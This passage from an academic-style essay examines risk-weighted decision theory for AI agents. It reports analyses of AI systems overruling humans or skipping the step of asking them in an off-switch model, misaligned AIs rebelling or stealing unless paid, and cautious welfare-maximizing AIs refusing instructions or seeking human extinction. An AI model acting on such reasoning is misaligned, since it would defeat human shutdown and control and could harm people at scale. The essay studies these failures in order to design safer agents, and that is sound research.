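Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2023), accepts part of this. He proves that if one option has a higher expected value than another, any agent with a continuous risk function will prefer it once the choice is repeated often enough. Under mild conditions, the same is true of a single choice followed by enough other risky ones. But this may take more choices than a person faces in a lifetime. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a $50 donation can either cure one person of blindness for certain or provide a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. By an illustrative calculation, Rhoda would have to face that choice about 320,000 times before she preferred the gamble. And however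 many choices a life contains, one of them can have stakes high enough that REU and expected value rank its options differently, such as a political leader's decision whether to start a war. Wilkinson argues that a theory which differs from its rival only in such cases is still a real alternative, because they are the most important cases to get right.

Some expected-utility agents stay cautious however many gambles they face. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) values a package of independent gambles at the sum of what each is worth to it alone, so if it refuses one gamble, it also refuses a package of a million independent copies.

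Repeating a gamble also helps only whoever receives the total. Suppose an AI adviser accepts, for each of 10,000 clients, a separate coin flip that loses $1,000 or wins $2,000. Together the clients will almost certainly gain about $5 million, but about 5,000 of them will each lose $1,000. The company can predict the total, but each client gets only one flip. Thoma's designer can add up lives because each life saved matters equally. When the stakes are a client's own savings, one client's gain doesn't make up for another's loss, so the large number of clients is no reason to ignore how cautious each of them is.

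### A car that changes lanes

Thoma's other case is harder for REU. A self-driving car is approaching a pedestrian stumbling at the roadside, while a car carrying two people comes up from behind in the next lane. Staying in lane has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 against 0.003. Thoma thinks that many people would still stay in lane, to rule out killing two people, and that this too is permissible.

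Rhoda doesn't share that preference. If each death is a loss of one unit, she values staying in lane at −0.0060 and changing lanes at −0.0040, so she changes lanes, as Eulalie does. When harms are this unlikely, squaring the probabilities roughly doubles the weight of each harm, so their order stays the same. Other smooth risk functions also multiply both harms by nearly the same factor, unless they bend very sharply just below certainty. If the function raises p to a power, the exponent has to be about 481 before the car stays in its lane. An agent that cautious would value a 99 per cent chance of a prize at less than a hundredth of the prize.

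Some statements of the theory allow a risk function with a jump at certainty, such as r(p) = 0.99p² for every p below 1. This function gives an extra 1 per cent of the total weight to the worst possible outcome, which is enough to keep the car in its lane. But the effect persists when the choice is repeated. Over 100,000 such encounters, always changing lanes kills 200 people on average and never changing kills 300. Thoma thinks a designer should clearly prefer always changing. An agent with this risk function would still never change lanes, because the worst conceivable result of changing is 200,000 deaths.

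REU therefore easily captures Thoma's judgement about the rescue, but it barely captures her judgement about the car. The weighted-linear rule that Williamson and Bottomley favour captures the judgement about the car easily. It keeps the car in its lane if an outcome with two deaths has more than about one and a half times the weight of an outcome with one death.

It is less clear whose caution would justify keeping the car in its lane. Suppose the three strangers in danger don't know which of them will be the pedestrian, and each thinks all three positions equally likely. Each then has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying if the car stays in lane and a 0.067 per cent chance if it changes. Each faces only two outcomes, living or dying, so anyone whose risk function always rises prefers the smaller chance of dying, however risk-avoidant they are. If they do know their positions, each wants the car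 to hit someone else. Either way, their attitudes to risk don't justify staying in lane. Caution about the total number of deaths has to come from whoever makes the choice, and an owner has only a weak claim to set it when other people bear the danger.

### Choosing for one other person

The claim is stronger when the person the agent serves bears the risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey by Thoma, gives the example of a patient who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, so Eulalie would take it. For Rhoda, the gamble is as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain, so she would choose the certain loss of two years.

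Thoma sets out three views of what a doctor should do for such a patient. On the permissive view, the doctor may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including the doctor's own. On the required view, one particular attitude is right when choosing for others, whatever the patient's attitude. On the deferential view, the doctor should follow the patient's attitude, or a best guess at it.

Buchak argued in 2017 that when we choose for another person, we should defer to their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise use the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them anyway, but doesn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to take the risk. On this view, people can reasonably object that a choice made for them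 was too daring, but not that it was too cautious, provided the caution was within reason.

This asymmetry is hard to justify. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, object that it assumes a strong form of risk aversion, because it treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than depriving them of a chance to gain. Suppose r(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable attitude. An adviser who knows nothing about a client's attitude must then refuse a coin flip that would either lose the client $1,000 or win them $2,900. A risk-neutral client could fairly complain that this refusal costs them $950 on average.

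Buchak has since offered a justification based on fairness among the person's possible future selves, with priority for the one who would be worst off. Thoma replies that Buchak must also explain why the same concern wouldn't call for caution when the person is known to be daring. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) again tied risky choices for another person to the distribution of benefits and burdens among people, and proposed a single scheme for known and unknown attitudes to risk.

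Deference to known attitudes is harder to defend on Buchak's theory than on some others. Suppose the doctor takes the gamble for Rhoda and she loses no years. Buchak regards a risk function as a way of pursuing ends, so on her view Rhoda has got everything she wanted. Other theorists, such as Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, hold that people can care about the chances themselves. If Rhoda does, the doctor has deprived her of something she valued, even though the gamble paid off. Respect for her autonomy might still require deference on Buchak's view, but Thoma doubts this, noting that a cautious person may be happy for someone more daring to act for them.

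The default is also difficult to extend to large groups. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen rejects the claim that the default requires caution on behalf of future generations. Mogensen argues that no known method of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the number of people can vary.

### Proxies and tools

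Clatterbuck and her co-authors gave the first long treatment of these questions for AI agents, starting from evidence that most people are risk-averse. In a 2002 experiment, Charles Holt and Susan Laury had people make ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each lottery rose from 10 to 100 per cent. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches, while Rhoda, if she valued every cent equally, would pick it six times. Depending on the experimental condition, 56 to 81 per cent of people were risk-averse, 13 to 29 per cent were risk-neutral and 6 to 15 per cent were risk-seeking. In a 1980 study, Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries that could pay more than a month's income. Nearly all were somewhat risk-averse, and they became more so as the stakes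 rose.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI agent. A proxy represents its user, as a personal assistant does when it writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, so it should match the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developer can fix its attitude to risk or offer a few versions, as a retirement plan offers conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios. The developer of a travel assistant could publish how often each version misses flights and how long its users wait in airports.

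They would limit how far even a proxy defers to its user. A developer shouldn't let a user's taste for risk make a car drive recklessly, or let a financial agent put all of someone's savings into lottery tickets. Caution can also be dangerous, depending on which risk the user wants to avoid. A passenger who is very averse to being late might get a car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, because that gives the best chance of arriving on time.

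A developer who wanted a proxy for Rhoda could try to estimate her risk function and build REU into the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against assuming that REU, or any other formal theory, correctly describes users. Experiments provide strong evidence against expected utility theory as a description of behaviour, but they don't support any single replacement. Different theories fit different people, and the same person may be cautious in one setting and daring in another. Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, for example. REU can allow for that with a risk function that overweights small chances of both the best and the worst results, but a single function can't also represent a person whose attitude changes with the setting.

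Another problem is that estimates of risk aversion from hypothetical lotteries shift with the size of the prizes, the probabilities and how the question is asked. A developer therefore can't read a user's r off a short questionnaire. Clatterbuck and colleagues put more trust in what people do, and in what they say about their general willingness to take risks, than in these estimates. They would start by sorting users into broad types, then refine the results with machine learning. The shifting estimates don't count against REU as a theory of rational choice, because it was never meant to predict what people do.

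### Matching a model to a person

Recent experiments suggest that training can give a language model a chosen attitude to risk, at least in simple choices. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested six small open models. They used six target formulas, including CARA and a version of prospect theory but not REU, to generate choices between pairs of lotteries. They then checked whether each model would choose as the formula did in new pairs.

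Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, helped the models match their targets, but putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't. After this training, the models matched their targets in about 85 to 98 per cent of new choices. The targets included some randomness, so even the correct formula would have scored only 94 to nearly 100 per cent. With four lotteries to choose from instead of two, the trained models scored 71 to 94 per cent. On a questionnaire about risk in different areas of life, the training changed the models' answers about money much more than their answers about health, ethics or social life. Real users would also be harder to match than a formula, because they are less consistent.

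Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave models descriptions of people and measured whether the models' choices showed a suitable degree of caution for each person. The models did reasonably well in simple situations but worse in complex economic ones. Preference training improved how they handled losses.

Models also have attitudes to risk that no user chose. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five tests of risk-taking, 100 times each. In one test, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67 per cent chance of losing the bet and a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times as much. A risk-neutral agent bets everything, because each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average. Some models did, and others bet nothing. Further training to be harmless, helpful and honest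 made several models more cautious. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to have a different effect. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with human subjects and with an agent that maximizes expected payoff. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to choose as the maximizing agent would, and the order and wording of the options made little difference. Conversational models chose slightly more like people, but order and wording affected their choices more. A cautious user who says nothing about risk may therefore get a nearly risk-neutral agent. A daring user may get an agent that is too cautious, since the extra caution that Ouyang and colleagues found persisted even when they told the models to take more risks.

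## How a risk-weighting AI would treat shutdown, payment and catastrophe

An agent with the wrong attitude to risk may lose its user money or waste their time. Safety researchers worry about larger failures, in which an AI resists shutdown, seizes power or causes a disaster while pursuing its goal. Whether a cautious agent is less likely to do these things depends on which option it regards as safe, and on whether its caution comes from the risk function or the utility function. In the illustrative calculations below, the REU agent has r(p) = p² unless stated otherwise.

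### Asking before acting

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the Off-Switch Game, a model of when a robot will let a human stop it. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human either approves the act, and the robot carries it out, or rejects it, which amounts to switching the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good or bad the act would be. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human approves exactly those acts with a utility of at least 0, the expected utility of waiting is at least as high as that of either other option. It is higher than both whenever the robot assigns some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad.

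Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out how much this proof assumes. The proof resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent never expects to lose by taking free information before it chooses. Good's theorem holds for agents that maximize EU and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. An REU agent may refuse free information because it gives extra weight to the possibility that the evidence will mislead it.

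In Neth's main example, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the REU agent still asks the human before acting. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user and thinks every value from −40 to 60 is equally likely. If it couldn't ask, an EU agent would book and the REU agent would not, but both prefer asking to booking or doing nothing. Any REU agent will ask if the human never errs, because asking then yields the value of the act when that is positive and 0 when it is negative. In every state, this is at least as good as booking or doing nothing.

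Human error can change this. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −90, and the human gives the wrong verdict 5 per cent of the time.

| Case | Rule | Act | Do nothing | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, human never errs | EU | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Hotel, human never errs | REU | −6.7 | 0 | 7.2 |
| +10 or −90, human errs 5% of the time | EU | −40 | 0 | 2.5 |
| +10 or −90, human errs 5% of the time | REU | −65 | 0 | −2.2 |

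In the second case, the EU agent asks the human and the REU agent does nothing. Asking carries a 2.5 per cent chance that the human will wrongly approve a disaster. The REU agent weights that chance at 4.9 per cent, and weights the 47.5 per cent chance of a gain at only 22.6 per cent.

The agent does refuse free information here. If it asked and heard a yes, it would be 95 per cent confident that the act was good, value the act at 0.25 and go ahead. It can foresee this, but it now values that plan at −2.2, so it would rather not hear the answer. A resolute agent could ask and then ignore the yes, but that would be no more useful to the human.

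The failure leaves the robot idle, just as switching it off would. The human loses the robot's help but keeps control, provided that idleness is harmless, which it might not be for an agent that runs a power grid.

Neth's other main objection is that the assistant may act without asking, a more dangerous failure to which EU agents are also prone. If the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, it is 90 per cent sure that the user would like it, so it will suspect that a rejection is a mistake. An EU agent books without asking once the human's error rate passes about 1.2 per cent. By an illustrative calculation, the risk-avoidant REU agent is slower to overrule the user, and keeps asking until the rate reaches about 2 per cent. A risk-inclined agent, with the square root of p as its risk function, is quicker to do so, and stops asking at about 0.9 per cent.

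If risk-weighting agents might not defer, one response is not to build them. Neth grants that this is reasonable, but replies that many people are sensitive to risk and might want AI agents to share their attitude, so giving up agents that can would be a significant loss. This reply is stronger for an agent that acts as its user's proxy than for one that runs a laboratory or a company's servers, where the agent doesn't need to match any one person's caution. But returning to EU would not guarantee deference either, since an EU agent with a confident enough opinion will also act without asking.

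### Paying an AI not to rebel

Shutdown matters most if an AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a fallback for that case in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They would train AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, and then pay them to cooperate. A misaligned AI would accept this deal if it preferred a likely, modest payment to a less likely conquest of the world.

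Their recommended form of caution is CARA, with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This function climbs steeply at first and never exceeds 1. In their main example, rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning an enormous prize and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it as promised. Different agents would need very different offers:

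| Agent | Smallest offer that buys cooperation |
|---|---|
| EU, linear utility | 98% of the prize |
| REU, linear utility | 96% of the prize |
| EU, CARA utility | about $394 |
| REU, CARA utility | about $325 |

The price is low mainly because of the utility function. The CARA agent gets nearly all the utility it could ever have from a few hundred dollars, so beyond that only the probabilities matter. If the AI discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. Risk weighting alone hardly changes the price, because it gives a 50 per cent chance and a 51 per cent chance almost the same weight. With linear utility and r(p) = pˣ, the exponent would have to be about 233 to reduce the price even to 1 per cent of the universe.

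No offer works on any of these agents if the agent thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill therefore see the scheme as a way to get honest work, including safety research, from AIs that are not yet that powerful.

They give four reasons for choosing CARA over other kinds of risk aversion, including Buchak's theory. One is that CARA utility has an upper limit. Without such a limit, a large enough prize could tempt the AI to rebel, however small its chance of success. This is not an objection to REU, because an REU agent can have the same utility function.

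An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) also makes the same choices however wealthy it is, so it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Under expected utility theory, these are the only risk-averse agents whose choices don't depend on wealth, but risk-weighted expected utility (REU) agents can have this property too. If an REU agent's utility is linear in money, adding $1 million to every outcome raises the value of every gamble by the same amount, so its choices stay the same. They also stay the same if it has CARA utility.

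The third reason counts against REU, because unrelated gambles affect an REU agent's preferences but not a CARA agent's. Trainers can therefore tell which choice a CARA agent should make without knowing what else it owns or expects to receive. With linear utility, for example, the REU agent values a coin flip for $100 at $25, so it prefers a sure $30. But if it is also waiting on an unrelated coin flip that will win or lose it $1,000, the flip for $100 adds $37.50 to the value of its position, and it prefers the flip. A trainer who didn't know about the larger bet would reward the wrong choice. For an REU agent with CARA utility, the same $1,000 bet raises the price of cooperation from about $325 to $375. This makes training harder, but the bargain would still work.

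The last reason is that a reflective AI would have little cause to abandon CARA. Since a CARA agent maximizes EU, it avoids the dominated strategies that trouble Rhoda, and the long-run argument doesn't affect it. The point about dominated strategies holds, because an REU agent can avoid them only by choosing resolutely. The point about the long run is weaker, because a risk-avoidant REU agent never values a gamble above its EU. If it has CARA utility, it will therefore refuse any package of gambles that an ordinary CARA agent would refuse in favour of a sure thing. Repetition can reduce only the extra caution that the risk function adds.

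That extra caution can also do harm. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an overly cautious AI might steal a little instead of working for more. In their example, it can steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Their CARA agent cooperates, and so does the REU agent with CARA utility, but the REU agent would steal if its risk function were r(p) = p⁴.

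### What researchers have trained so far

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but the scheme works only if the AI is also cautious about enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to be cautious in low-stakes choices, then gave it choices with astronomical prizes. Before training, the model chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", about 2 per cent of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70 per cent, and training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52 per cent. Steering the model's internal activations, without retraining it, gave 39 per cent. The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet consistent enough to rely on.

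In a follow-up study, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) replaced example gambles with a description of a character. They wrote constitutions with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control" and trained four models to behave as if the text were always in their instructions. When the researchers changed the form of the test, for instance by replacing numerical chances with words, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average. Models trained on the original form of the test did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. The two Gemma models showed no such advantage, and the larger one was too cautious on every gamble close to the point of indifference. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate reward.

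Both studies trained models to have diminishing marginal utility, not risk weighting. At low stakes, the two kinds of agent often choose alike. For example, each takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100. But the CARA agent values an even chance of any sum, however large, at no more than $69, while the REU agent with linear utility values it at a quarter of the sum. A model that learned the REU rule from small gambles would look safe in training but gamble on an astronomical prize. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an REU agent would behave.

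No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to choose among gambles by REU. The closest work is *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to improve the average score of their worst answers, with the user setting what share of answers counts as the worst. With linear utility, this is REU with a risk function that stays at 0 until p is high and then rises in a straight line to 1. But the gamble here is over which answer the model produces, and training it to write fewer terrible answers doesn't show that it would turn down a risky plan. Outside language models, *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) trained reinforcement-learning agents with pessimistic weights on probability and no change to the utility of rewards, which shows that risk weighting can be trained in such agents.

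### When extinction looks like the safe option

The REU agent in the shutdown example stayed idle because idleness guaranteed an outcome worth 0. Human extinction plays the same role in some moral calculations, because it rules out both the vast happiness and the vast misery that a long future could contain. In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that someone who ranks futures by total welfare and is risk-avoidant enough should hasten extinction instead of trying to prevent it.

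Suppose humanity's survival would bring a 60 per cent chance of a future worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. Survival has an EU of 20 but an REU of −28. When the good and bad futures differ from 0 by the same amount, the REU agent prefers survival to extinction only if the chance of the good one is above about 71 per cent. Pettigrew adds that choices made for other people should lean towards the attitudes of the more cautious among them. If so, the conclusion applies even to people who are not cautious themselves.

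Mogensen objects to this last step on the grounds that there is no known acceptable way to combine attitudes to risk for populations of variable size. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that is itself risk-avoidant and cares only about total welfare.

Such an agent's behaviour would also depend on how likely it already thought human extinction was. Most real choices change the odds of extinction slightly rather than making it certain or impossible. If the agent puts the risk at 10 per cent, cutting it to 5 per cent raises the REU from −29.9 to −29.1, so the agent will help. If it puts the risk at 50 per cent, cutting it to 45 per cent lowers the REU from −27.0 to −28.3, so the agent will want the risk to go up. The agent switches from wanting less risk to wanting more at about 23 per cent. Below that, it would choose certain extinction over its present prospects if it could, yet it would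 also work to make extinction slightly less likely. The same feature of REU made Rhoda pay to avoid a coin toss between two options she valued equally.

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge a similar danger with CARA. If an AI cares only about human welfare, and each dollar buys the same amount of it, an AI that is risk-averse in dollars is also risk-averse in welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good if the instruction also carried a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out such a future.

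On small risks of disaster, CARA is far more extreme than REU. CARA utility has a ceiling but no floor, and falls faster and faster as outcomes get worse. This curvature makes an AI willing to cooperate for small payments, but it also makes remote disasters dominate the AI's choices. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, a CARA AI that wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An REU agent that has linear utility and squares probabilities would take that gamble for a single blue paperclip, because squaring at most doubles the weight of the bad outcome.

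Thornley and MacAskill answer partly that payment lets the AI soften a catastrophe, for example by doing some good before it happens. If the AI is more than 50 per cent sure that it would receive and spend its payment in the worlds where catastrophe strikes, it will obey even an instruction that doubles the risk. At 90 per cent, it will tolerate a tenfold increase. If the risk starts very low, an instruction might multiply it a thousandfold, and the AI would then need to be more than 99.9 per cent sure to obey. They accept that this doesn't completely solve the problem, and advise companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare. An AI's concern for welfare should operate within rules, laws and the instructions of the people it works for.

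The same advice answers Pettigrew's argument as it applies to AI design. The argument applies only to an agent that will do anything to bring about a future it ranks higher. An agent that is forbidden to kill, and treats the ban as a limit on its options rather than one more factor to weigh, can be risk-avoidant about everything else.

### Would an advanced AI stay risk-avoidant?

All this would matter less if capable AIs were bound to end up maximizing EU. Some argue that they are, because someone can exploit an agent that violates expected utility theory by offering it a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. On this view, advanced AIs will avoid such losses and so will come to act as EU maximizers.

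Bales (2023) concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that this argument fails. One gap in the argument is that a resolute REU agent avoids dominated strategies without maximizing EU. An agent that is exploitable in principle may also rarely meet anyone able to exploit it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise deny that rational agents, human or artificial, must comply with expected utility theory. Exact compliance may be infeasible anyway, since Neth notes that maximizing EU is computationally intractable.

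Evidence from current models doesn't settle whether they weigh risk as REU describes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models chose among investments almost perfectly consistently, ranking options in a stable order and preferring a higher return when the risk was the same. But an REU agent can be just as consistent. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither EU nor prospect theory captured the risky choices of the small model Gemma-2-9B.

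The pressure to avoid exploitation could still change how an REU agent behaves. If the agent responds by choosing resolutely, the long-run argument applies to it. Its risk function would then have little effect on routine work, which involves many small-stakes choices. The risk function would matter most in a single gamble large enough to outweigh everything else in the plan, such as an attempt to take over the world.
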